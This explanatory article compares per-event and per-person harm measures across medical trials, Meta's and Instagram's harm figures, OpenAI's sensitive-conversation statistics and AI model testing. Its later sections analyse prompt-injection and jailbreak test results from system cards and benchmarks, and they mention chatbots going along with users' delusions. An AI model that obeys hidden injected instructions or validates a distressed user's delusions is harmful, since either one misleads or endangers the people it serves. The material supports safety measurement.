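The German institute IQWiG, which assesses the benefits of medical treatments, largely shared the agency's caution. Its *Comments on 'Draft qualification opinion of clinically interpretable treatment effect measures'* say that the frequency of hospital stays should not be interpreted separately from deaths. IQWiG criticised the draft for leaving out models that analyse both together, and asked for an analysis of every relevant type of repeated event, not just one the researchers selected. The agency replied that the joint models deserved more study but that complexity had no value in itself.

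Two European federations, EFPIA for drug companies and EFSPI for statisticians in the industry, argued that the problem of small trials was separate from the choice of measure, because researchers could make a trial large enough to rule out a given increase in deaths whichever measure they used for hospital stays. The federations also said that no published trial had found fewer hospital stays but more deaths. The agency also knew of no robust example in a whole trial population, but was less sure about subgroups.

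AstraZeneca suggested counting first events in trials that aim to prevent heart failure, and all events in trials with patients who already have it. This is a sensible starting point, since a first hospital stay often marks the onset of the disease, but the agency declined to make it a general rule. FDA staff noted that a count of hospital stays does not reflect their length, so two one-day stays count as worse than one seven-day stay.

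Stephen Senn, a consultant statistician, thought the opinion was too negative. He argued that the agency was inconsistent in objecting to adding deaths and hospital stays together while accepting the time until whichever comes first, which also combines them. The agency conceded that the existing measure has this problem too, so its objection to combining the two is weaker than its objection to interpreting hospital stays without considering survival.

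### A trial that counted first and total events

FINEARTS-HF tested the drug finerenone in 6,001 people with heart failure and used the total number of events as its main measure. An event was a cardiovascular death, or a hospital stay or urgent visit for worsening heart failure. Solomon, McMurray and colleagues (2024), in *Finerenone in Heart Failure with Mildly Reduced or Preserved Ejection Fraction*, report these results after a median of 32 months:

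| | Finerenone | Placebo | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total events | 1,083 | 1,283 | 0.84 (0.74–0.95) |
| People with at least one event | 624 of 3,003 (20.8%) | 719 of 2,998 (24.0%) | 0.87 (0.79–0.95) |
| Events per affected person | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.97 |

The last two ratios and the confidence interval for the risk ratio were calculated from the published counts. Most of the reduction came from fewer people having any event. People who did have events had almost as many each as those who had events in the placebo group. Counting all events did not strengthen the evidence in this trial, because the confidence interval was wider for the rate ratio than for the risk ratio.

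In the finerenone group, 8.1% of people died from cardiovascular causes, compared with 8.7% in the placebo group. The hazard ratio (the ratio of death rates) was 0.93 (0.78 to 1.11). Because survival was so similar, deaths probably distorted the comparison of total events only slightly.

### What falls trials agreed to report

Falls researchers have tried to get trials to report more than one measure. *Development of a common outcome data set for fall injury prevention trials* (2005), published by a European network, recommends that trials report the number of falls and their rate per person-year, the number of people who fell and the number who fell frequently, the time to the first fall, and the absolute difference in risk between groups.

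Copsey, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *Appraising the uptake and use of recommendations*, checked 32 trials that cited the recommendations and reported falls:

| Measure | Trials reporting it |
|---|---|
| Number of people who fell | 81% |
| Number of falls | 78% |
| Number of frequent fallers | 50% |
| Falls per person-year | 50% |
| Time to first fall | 25% |
| Absolute difference in risk | 3% |

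Compliance across all falls trials was probably lower, because researchers who cite recommendations are more likely to follow them. It is also unclear whether the recommendations improved the reporting of rates. In *Systematic review of definitions and methods of measuring falls*, Hauer, Lamb and colleagues (2006) examined 90 earlier publications, but they report the share that gave a fall rate as 28% in the text and 49% in a table.

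*Factors associated with reporting of the Prevention of Falls Network Europe* (Korall, Steliga and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to July 2021 and found that 89% of 85 trial reports included some measure of falls. It did not record which measure, so it does not show whether more trials now report both the rate of falls and the number of people who fell.

The outcomes recommended in Copsey and colleagues' summary do not include deaths. Many care home residents die or move away within a year, so a trial in care homes could meet every recommendation on falls and still leave readers unable to tell whether a difference in survival had affected the result.

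## Platforms and chatbots: counting views, messages or users

Social media companies usually measure harm per view of a post, and AI companies often measure it per message. Surveys of users count people instead, and the results can be hundreds of times higher. In 2021 a senior Meta executive said that hate speech made up 0.05% of views on Facebook. In a Meta survey the same year, 25.3% of Instagram users said they had witnessed hate on Instagram in the past week. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by CCDH, a group that campaigns against online hate, cites both figures to argue that Meta plays down harm. But a gap this large could arise even if both figures were correct and counted the same kind of content.

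### Meta's share of views

Meta defines prevalence as the share of content views that were of rule-breaking material. In *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*, Facebook argues that content does harm by being seen, and that one post may go viral while another reaches nobody. A count of posts would treat the two alike. A count of views also covers every way the company can fail, whether it finds a post too late, takes too long to review it, wrongly leaves it up or never finds it.

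Facebook compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. But people in one city breathe much the same air, while each user has their own feed, so a prevalence of 0.05% could mean that everyone sees a little hate speech or that a few people see a lot. Meta acknowledges that the measure assumes the impact of violating content is proportional to the number of views.

Meta estimates prevalence by having reviewers label a sample of views, and it samples more heavily where violations are more likely. When violations are very rare, reviewers find too few for a precise estimate, so Meta publishes only an upper limit. The sample covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views but excludes private conversations.

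### Instagram's survey of users

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, consulted for Instagram on users' well-being from 2019 to 2021. His team created the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), which the company used for a survey between June 27 and July 8, 2021. According to CCDH, almost 240,000 users took part.

The survey covered 22 kinds of bad experience, and each respondent answered questions about five of them, chosen at random. Respondents could answer "yes" for the last seven days, "yes" for longer ago, or "no". An older Meta survey also included the "longer ago" answer to reduce over-reporting, because it lets people mention an earlier experience without placing it in the past week.

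Of those asked, 30.3% had seen misinformation, 25.3% had witnessed hate, 11.9% had received unwanted sexual advances and 6.7% had seen self-harm content. People who had encountered hate, unwanted advances or self-harm content had done so three or four times on average.

The results became public as a court exhibit, a slide deck in which Instagram (2024) reports that 51.6% of respondents had at least one bad experience in the past week. This figure is easy to misread, for two reasons that work in opposite directions:

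- The 22 experiences include seeing too many ads, app crashes and feeling that too few people see one's posts, so the figure is not the share of people who saw something dangerous.
- Each person answered questions about only five experiences, so the share who had at least one of all 22 must have been higher. It would have been about 96% if the experiences were equally common and independent of each other. The true figure is probably lower, because bad experiences tend to happen to the same people.

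The figures for teenagers have a different problem. In October 2021 Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Béjar's *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, a set of papers with his notes, explains that this percentage was unadjusted. Its denominator included only users of that age who had reported at least one bad experience.

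According to the deck, 54.1% of users aged 13 to 15 had at least one, and 54.1% of 24.4% is 13.2%. That matches the adjusted figure of 13% in *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article. The same correction lowers the share who felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts from 39.4% to about 21%. These are still large shares for a single week, but the original figures were almost twice as high.

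### Counting encounters as well as people

Instagram asked people who had a bad experience how often it had happened that week, and used the answers to calculate encounters per person. Seeing too many political posts ranked 12th of the 22 experiences by share of people affected but seventh by encounters per person, because the people who had this experience had it often. The true difference may be larger, because Instagram counted any answer of "10 or more" as ten.

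The survey was also an experiment, because Instagram had withheld some of its recent changes from a control group, called a holdout, and surveyed both this group and ordinary users. Ordinary users were significantly less likely to have seen disturbing violent images or to have had trouble posting, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The company needed the holdout to distinguish the effects of its changes from those of other changes over time.

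But Instagram compared the shares of people affected, which makes improvements hard to detect when experiences recur. The company chose the sample size to detect a difference of one percentage point. The 11.9% of people who encountered unwanted advances did so about 3.5 times each, which implies that the number of encounters varies greatly between people. Under the gamma-Poisson model, preventing a fifth of everyone's unwanted advances would lower the share only from 11.9% to about 10.9%. A worthwhile improvement could therefore barely change the share, while a comparison of encounters per person might reveal it.

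### Why views and people give such different answers

The gap between 0.05% and 25.3% has at least two causes. The first figure is a share of views, while the second is a share of people. The definitions of harm also differ, because Meta's reviewers apply its rules and survey respondents use their own judgement.

The first cause could explain the difference on its own. If 25.3% of people each witness hate 3.5 times a week, the average over all users is 0.89 encounters per person per week. At a prevalence of 0.05%, someone would have 0.89 encounters after viewing about 1,770 posts. The two figures would therefore correspond to the same amount of hate if the average user viewed about 250 posts a day. This is only an illustration, because one figure is for Facebook and the other for Instagram, and neither comes with the number of posts people viewed. Instagram planned to add each respondent's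 views from its own logs to the survey data, so the company could have made a better calculation.

A similar calculation applies to Twitter's claim in 2023 that more than 99% of the content people saw there was "healthy". If exactly 1% was unhealthy and spread evenly, someone who viewed 100 tweets would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one unhealthy tweet. After 500 tweets the chance would be 99%.

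The definitions also differ. Béjar's email describes a comment telling his 16-year-old daughter to "get back to the kitchen", which upset her but did not come close to breaking Instagram's rules. According to Béjar, Facebook users in a 2018 study found borderline posts just as harmful as posts that broke the rules. *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"*, by the researchers behind a large survey of social media users, similarly reports that Twitter users complained of misogyny, insults and constant arguing, most of which the platform would allow. The researchers don't want companies to remove all such content, because they think people should be free to be angry or unkind.

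Prevalence also excludes private messages, which widens the gap further. Of the people who received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram, 68.6% said it had happened in direct messages. If Meta stopped all of those messages, its prevalence figure would not change. Removing more rule-breaking posts would lower prevalence but might barely change the survey results, if most bad experiences come from posts that the rules allow.

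Two further figures would separate the causes. One is the share of people who saw at least one rule-breaking post in a week, which uses Meta's definition but counts people. The other is the share of views that users found harmful, which uses the users' definition but counts views. Béjar asked Zuckerberg to have the company find out which content was causing bad experiences and what percentage of it broke the rules.

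### Meta's reply and the 2026 trial

In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens*, a Meta spokesman calls it "absurd" to suggest that user surveys and prevalence conflict, and says the company acts on both. He also notes that the survey covered users worldwide and did not define unwanted advances precisely. That is a fair caution about the 13% figure, although a precise definition might have excluded some messages that respondents found threatening.

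The dispute reached a federal court in August 2026, when a group of US states put Meta on trial over alleged harm to children. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that Béjar cited the internal surveys as evidence that Meta knew about the risks. Meta's lawyer replied that the company had tried to address those risks and had not deceived the public. IBTimes UK's *Meta Under Fire After Whistleblower Claims* reports Béjar's claim that some bad experiences were up to 100 times as common as Meta's public figures suggested.

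A ratio like this depends on how many posts people view and on the period the survey covers, so it does not measure how much a company understates harm. If Instagram had asked about the past month instead of the past week, more people would have answered yes and the ratio would have been larger, even with no change on the platform. Béjar's stronger argument is that prevalence leaves out private messages and harmful content that breaks no rule.

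Meta settled within ten days of the trial's start, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to limit how long teenagers can use its apps each day and at night, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Prevalence is a poor measure of what such limits achieve. If a teenager views 150 posts a day instead of 250, and 0.05% of them still break the rules, the number of rule-breaking posts they see falls by 40% while prevalence stays the same. A weekly count of rule-breaking posts seen per teenager would show this drop.

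An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data to check whether the company carries out the agreement. But the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the figures.

### Surveys that cover several platforms

Researchers at the University of Southern California run the Neely Social Media Index, a nationally representative survey of US adults. They ask whether, in the past 28 days, people witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively, and on which platform. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* compares surveys a year apart, starting in March 2023. The share of adults with a negative experience on at least one platform fell from about a third to 26.75%.

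The share of each platform's users who had a negative experience fell by 37% on Nextdoor, 36% on Reddit, 34% on TikTok and 21% on Facebook. It rose slightly on Instagram, LinkedIn and Discord, but the increases were not statistically significant. More than a fifth of X users had a negative experience, the highest share of any platform.

The researchers thought it unlikely that people had learned to answer "no" to avoid the follow-up questions, partly because the decline was concentrated on a few platforms that had made relevant changes. But the survey counts people, so it cannot show whether those who still had bad experiences had fewer of them. The researchers also note that most users could be having fewer bad experiences while some groups have more.

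A survey also can't show whether a platform caused the experience. Many people on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood app, were upset because they had learned about crimes near their homes. Hiding news of crime could reduce the share of users who are upset, but it would not make anyone safer.

Newer surveys have extended this approach to teenagers. *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram and TikTok* (Dolan, 2026) describes a US survey in which Instagram and TikTok users were much more likely than YouTube users to report lost sleep and negative comparisons with others. *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026) reports that University of Southern California researchers hope such data will help families and companies.

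In *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026) argue that measuring harms on every platform would give companies a reason to design for safety. Haidt and Hancock disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, but both want better data.

Ranking platforms by the share of users affected would need some adjustment for time spent. A platform that people use for two hours a day will affect a larger share of its users than one they use for ten minutes, even if each minute is equally safe. Instagram's researchers gave the same warning about comparing parts of their own app. In car safety statistics, deaths per driver likewise depend partly on how far people drive, so they measure something different from deaths per mile.

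### Cheaper labelling

Until recently, estimating the share of views that go to policy-violating content was slow because people had to label the content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, now makes this estimate every day with a language model. The system labels more than a million items a day, at about 5% of the cost of human labels.

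Pinterest's method has three steps:

1. It samples posts, choosing those with many views or a high risk score more often. In three policy areas this raised the proportion of violating posts in the sample between 6 and 11 times.
2. The language model labels each sampled post according to the written policy, and human experts check some of the labels.
3. It gives less weight to posts that were more likely to enter the sample. The final estimate therefore reflects all views, and the extra high-risk posts do not inflate it.

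Labelling errors can greatly distort estimates of prevalence when violations are rare. If 0.05% of views are of violating content, a model that wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless views would double the estimate. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, which subtracts the false positive rate from the measured prevalence and divides the result by the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate. Pinterest prefers to monitor these error rates without correcting its main figure for them.

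Pinterest found that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is unsurprising because many people never report what they see. Béjar estimated that about 1% of Instagram users with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of those cases. A count of reports is therefore a poor substitute for either the incident rate or the share of people affected.

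Pinterest samples posts, so its design does not measure the share of people who saw at least one violating post. To measure that share, a company would have to sample people and label everything they saw in a week. Cheap labelling makes this much more realistic. If each person viewed 1,770 posts a week, a system that labelled a million posts a day could cover 4,000 people in about a week, or sooner if many of them saw the same posts.

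### OpenAI's figures for users and messages

In October 2025 OpenAI published both kinds of figure for its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
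| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |

These figures show how often users seem to be in distress or too attached to ChatGPT, which is when a bad reply would be most dangerous. They do not measure harm done by ChatGPT. Even if it answered every such message perfectly, the figures for psychosis might not change, because people would still have symptoms.

For the first two rows, dividing one share by the other gives the number of flagged messages per affected user. If *M* is the average number of messages per active user per week, then

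**flagged messages per affected user = *M* × share of messages / share of users**

If users send an average of *M* messages a week, an affected user would have about *M* / 7 flagged messages a week for psychosis or mania and *M* / 5 for emotional reliance. If *M* were 35, for example, these would be about five and seven messages. OpenAI's announcement does not give *M*.

Rounding adds a lot of uncertainty. A published 0.01% could be between 0.005% and 0.015%, so with 35 messages a week, the figure for psychosis or mania could be between about two and eight. One more decimal place would make the comparison much more useful.

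The same calculation does not work for suicide. The share of users includes only those whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of messages also includes implicit signs, and thoughts of suicide without a plan. Some of the flagged messages therefore come from people outside the 0.15%, so the calculation would overstate how many flagged messages each affected user sends.

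### How false alarms affect the count of users

OpenAI warns that its system flags some harmless conversations, because a system strict enough to avoid this would miss too many dangerous ones. Such errors can distort the share of users flagged much more than the share of messages flagged.

Suppose that 10,000 users send a million messages, of which 50 show real signs of mania, five from each of ten people. The system detects 45 of these messages, including at least one from each person, but it also flags 55 harmless messages from 55 other people. It therefore flags 100 messages, twice the true number, and 65 people, more than six times the true number. The overcount is larger for people because real signs tend to come from the same few people, while false alarms are spread across many.

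The choice of count also changes how effective an intervention appears. If ChatGPT helped all ten people so well that their signs disappeared, flagged messages would fall by 45%, but flagged users would fall by only 15%. A company that reports the share of users should therefore check a sample of flagged users by hand, not just a sample of flagged messages. Even careful checks leave some doubt. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

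### From a week to a year

The weekly share of users is a poor measure of how many people show these signs over a year because, as with monthly falls, the yearly number depends on whether the same people show them each week. The table assumes the same users are active every week for 52 weeks and that 0.07% of them show signs of psychosis or mania each week.

| Who shows signs | Share of users over the year |
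|---|---|
| The same people every week | 0.07% |
| Only people in a prone 1% of users, each with a 7% chance per week | 0.98% |
| A new random selection each week | 3.58% |
| Different people every week | 3.64% |

The yearly total could thus be from 700 to about 36,000 people per million users. The two extremes are unlikely, because episodes of psychosis or mania often last longer than a week but rarely a whole year. OpenAI could narrow the range by counting how many of the people flagged in one week had been flagged in earlier weeks.

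As in the earlier examples, an intervention looks weaker over a longer window. Suppose an intervention halves the weekly chance for each prone person in the second row, from 7% to 3.5%. The weekly share also halves, to 0.035%, but the yearly share falls only from 0.98% to 0.84%, because most prone people still have at least one bad week during the year.

### What 65% fewer bad replies means for users

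OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, reduced replies that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, by 65% in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. The estimates are based on real use and compare the updated model with the version of GPT-5 released on August 15, 2025.

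They are changes in the share of replies in sensitive conversations that are bad. They do not show how many fewer people received at least one bad reply, which depends on how many replies each person gets in these conversations and how often the old model failed. The next table assumes that the update cuts the chance of failure by 65% for every reply and that failures are independent.

| Sensitive replies per person | Share with at least one bad reply if 1% were bad before | Risk ratio | Share with at least one bad reply if 10% were bad before | Risk ratio |
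|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% → 0.35% | 0.35 | 10% → 3.5% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 9.6% → 3.4% | 0.36 | 65% → 30% | 0.46 |
| 50 | 39% → 16% | 0.41 | 99% → 83% | 0.84 |

With few replies or a low failure rate, the share of people affected falls by almost as much as the rate. With 50 replies and a failure rate of 10%, most people still get at least one bad reply after the update. OpenAI gives no absolute failure rate for real use, so its announcement does not show which row applies. It publishes failure rates for deliberately difficult tests but warns that they are not typical of real use.

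Bad replies are probably not independent. Someone in a long conversation about a delusion may get several in a row, because a chatbot that has gone along with the delusion once may keep doing so. Suppose 900 people get one bad reply each and 100 people get 11 each, for a total of 2,000. An update that prevents 1,300 of these replies cuts the rate by 65%, but the fall in the number of people affected depends on which replies it prevents. If it prevents all 900 single bad replies and leaves seven for each of the other 100 people, the number of people affected falls by 90%. If it prevents ten for each of those 100 people and only 300 of the single ones, the number falls by 30%.

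The number of sensitive replies can also change. For example, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. If people stop sooner because of these reminders, they will receive fewer bad replies even at the same rate per reply. A chatbot that people find more comforting could have the opposite effect by attracting more of the conversations in which it sometimes fails.

The comparison with the August version was also not a randomised trial, as far as the announcement shows. OpenAI had started sending some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which could have changed the mix of conversations the updated model handled. The 65% reduction is too large to dismiss for this reason, but its exact size is uncertain.

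A better test would resemble Instagram's holdout. OpenAI could randomly assign users to the old or new version and record each user's sensitive replies and bad replies over the same period, including users who had none. It would have to assign versions by user because, if each conversation got a random version, most frequent users would get both, and nobody could compare the share of people affected under each. Keeping distressed people on a worse model would be hard to justify, but companies often release updates in stages, and randomizing the order in which users get the update would allow a short comparison without delaying it for long.

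### Messages, conversations and users

Companies can also count conversations, a unit between the message and the user. Suppose 1,000 people each have five conversations in a week, with eight replies in each, and 40 of the 40,000 replies are bad. The table shows three ways those 40 could occur.

| Who gets the 40 bad replies | Share of replies | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
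| 40 people, one each | 0.1% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| 8 people, five each in one conversation | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| 8 people, one in each of five conversations | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The share of replies is the same in all of these cases. The share of conversations is different in the second, where a few conversations go badly wrong, but it is the same whether 40 people have one problem each or eight people have a problem every time they use the chatbot. The share of users differs between those last two cases, but is the same in the second and third. A company that recorded an anonymous user number and a conversation number for each bad reply could publish all three shares.

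OpenAI's more recent figures are based on test conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports tests of an update that helps ChatGPT detect gradually building danger. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively, on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The announcement gives no share of users or of real messages.

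These percentages also can't be compared with the earlier 65%, because they measure an increase in safe responses, while the 65% was a decrease in unsafe ones. If safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, that would be a 50% improvement, and unsafe responses would fall by a third. A rise from 60% to 90% would also be a 50% improvement, but unsafe responses would fall by three-quarters.

The tests that span several conversations address a problem that counts of single messages or conversations can miss. Someone may show signs of wanting to hurt another person in one conversation and ask an apparently ordinary question in the next. A reviewer who saw only the second conversation could reasonably rate ChatGPT's answer as safe. To help ChatGPT connect the two, OpenAI now has a model write short notes on serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. Measuring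 how well the notes work in real use requires following each user across conversations.

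## Model testing: failures per attempt and tasks with any failure

Developers can also look for failures before release by giving a model the same task many times. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may handle a task safely 99 times and fail on the next attempt. Each task takes the place of a person, and each attempt is an exposure. The failure rate is the number of failed attempts divided by all attempts. The share affected is the proportion of tasks with at least one failure in *k* attempts.

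If every task has the same probability *p* of failing at each attempt, and attempts are independent, a task gets through all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So

**share of tasks with any failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k***

If every task has an independent 1% chance of failing on each attempt, 63% of tasks fail at least once in 100 attempts. If one task in a hundred always fails and the others never do, the failure rate is also 1%, but only 1% of tasks have any failure. The table shows the effect of an update that halves the failure rate.

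| Source of the 1% failure rate | Effect of the update | Share of tasks with any failure in 100 attempts | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task fails 1% of the time | Every task fails half as often | 63% → 39% | 0.62 |
| One task in ten fails 10% of the time | Those tasks fail half as often | 10% → 9.9% | 0.99 |
| One task in a hundred always fails | Those tasks fail half of the time | 1% → 1% | 1.00 |
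| One task in a hundred always fails | Half of those tasks never fail again | 1% → 0.5% | 0.50 |

The share of tasks with any failure is a poor guide to the failure rate per attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a model on 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, and found by manual inspection that about 42% of the requests, or 21, got at least one harmful answer. The failure rate per attempt could then be anywhere from 0.42%, if each of the 21 got exactly one harmful answer, to 42%, if they got one every time.

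### Attack tests in recent system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives both measures for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. An "attack success rate" is a failure rate, because the model fails when an attack succeeds.

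An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, with and without an extra safeguard that checks material for hidden instructions. Anthropic reports results for an earlier attacker and a stronger one. The ratios in the table were calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Model and attacker | Successful attempts, without → with safeguard | Scenarios with any success (of 40) | Rate ratio | Risk ratio |
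|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, stronger | 90.93% → 18.21% | 40 → 40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Sonnet 5, stronger | 19.47% → 15.76% | 36 → 35 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Opus 5, earlier | 2.68% → 0.39% | 27 → 11 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Fable 5.1, earlier | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

For Opus 5, the safeguard stopped at least 80% of the attempts by either attacker that would otherwise have succeeded. The stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario within 200 attempts. The share of scenarios with any failure is saturated at that point, because even if every scenario had a success rate of 18%, the chance that all 200 attempts would fail is practically zero. An attacker with only one attempt per scenario would succeed in about 7 of the 40 scenarios with the safeguard, compared with 36 without it.

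The more useful measure therefore depends on how many attempts a real attacker gets. Anthropic calls its test deliberately permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios and can keep trying. Real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and each attempt makes detection more likely.

Fable 5.1's results also partly reflect the older Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's safety filters pass some requests to it. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. Without the extra safeguard, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a failure.

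In another test, Fable 5.1 had fewer failures per attempt than Opus 5 but failed in more scenarios. Across 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, Fable 5.1 failed in two of 2,800 attempts and Opus 5 in five. Fable 5.1's failures were in two different scenarios, while Opus 5's were all in one. Anthropic attributes no importance to the difference in rates, since chance could easily explain it. Chance could also easily explain the difference between two scenarios and one.

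### How failures cluster

Comparing results for one attempt with results for many attempts shows whether failures cluster in certain scenarios. The last column of the next table applies the formula above to the result for one attempt. The tests differ between rows, so the table cannot be used to rank the models.

| Model | Success of one attempt | At least one success | Expected if all scenarios were alike |
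|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 attempts | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 attempts | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 attempts | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 attempts | 6% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also gives 33.6% after ten attempts. All three results fit a simple mixture in which each attack has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. Attacks would then succeed within ten attempts in 34% of scenarios and within 100 attempts in 63%. Three figures are too few to prove this explanation, and scenarios where attacks very rarely succeed would look the same as scenarios where they never do.

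For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the share of scenarios with any failure after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in Anthropic's September card. The difference therefore probably comes from only three scenarios, and thousands of attempts do not make up for testing so few scenarios.

Changes to a test can also look like changes in a model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a result of 2.0% after 15 attempts from the card published with Opus 5. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model after the same number of attempts. Between the two cards, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic started including answers from older models that take over blocked requests.

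Few other developers publish enough data to check for clustering. In a mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison, only Anthropic showed how prompt-injection results changed with more attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

A model's settings can change how failures cluster without changing how many there are. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports tests of 100 harmful prompts at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The average failure rate stayed almost the same except at the highest temperatures, but the failure probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a prompt fails either always or never, and the share of prompts with any failure equals the failure rate. At higher temperatures,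 more prompts can fail at least once, so the share rises with the number of attempts.

The chance of at least one failure also depends on whether every attempt uses the same prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives formulas for both cases. If each attempt uses a new prompt, drawn at random, the chance depends only on the average failure rate. If all attempts use one prompt, it also depends heavily on how much failures cluster on particular prompts. The paper describes the differences between prompts with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, much as the gamma distribution describes differences between people's rates.

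When the number of attempts per prompt, *N*, is large, the share of prompts that have never failed shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), more slowly for smaller α. With an α of 0.1 and an average failure rate of 1%, 22% of prompts fail at least once in 100 attempts. Halving every prompt's failure probability lowers this share only to 17%. With ten times as many attempts, only about a fifth of the prompts that had not yet failed would do so.

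### Errors from grading and stopping early

Grading mistakes also accumulate over attempts. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will record at least one failure for 63% of requests that get 100 harmless answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found failures for 42% of requests by manual inspection, while three automatic graders reported 50%, 80% and 100% for the same answers.

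Stopping a test after the first failure can understate the failure rate per attempt. Suppose one task in a hundred always fails and the others never do, and the researchers plan 100 attempts at each task but move on once it fails. They will record one failure in 9,901 attempts, a rate of 0.01% instead of 1%. The share of tasks with any failure will still be correct. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers choose the number of attempts in advance, report results both per attempt and cumulatively, and say what they did after an early success.

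### Success in every run

Tests of whether AI agents do their work correctly use the same mathematics. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"). This is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of a task, averaged over tasks. The share of tasks with any failure in *k* runs is therefore 1 minus pass^k.

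Pass@k, an older score with a similar name, is the probability of at least one success in *k* runs. It suits work such as programming, where someone can test several answers and keep one that works. A customer whose refund goes wrong does not benefit if the agent would get it right on another run.

Researchers can estimate both scores from more than *k* runs. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs of a task, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 28/45, or 62%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%.

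*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in 61% of single runs of the shop tasks but succeeded in all eight runs on only 25% of the tasks. If every task had been equally difficult, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61^8). It was higher because GPT-4o handled some tasks reliably and failed often at others.

Newer models show the same pattern. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times. An attempt succeeded only if the model made all the required changes to the records and no others. The last three columns were calculated from the published scores.

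| Model | Success in one run | Success in all 20 runs | Failure rate per run | Tasks with any failure | Failures per affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 33.5% | 52.5% | 12.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 42.6% | 82.4% | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 48.3% | 89.1% | 10.8 |

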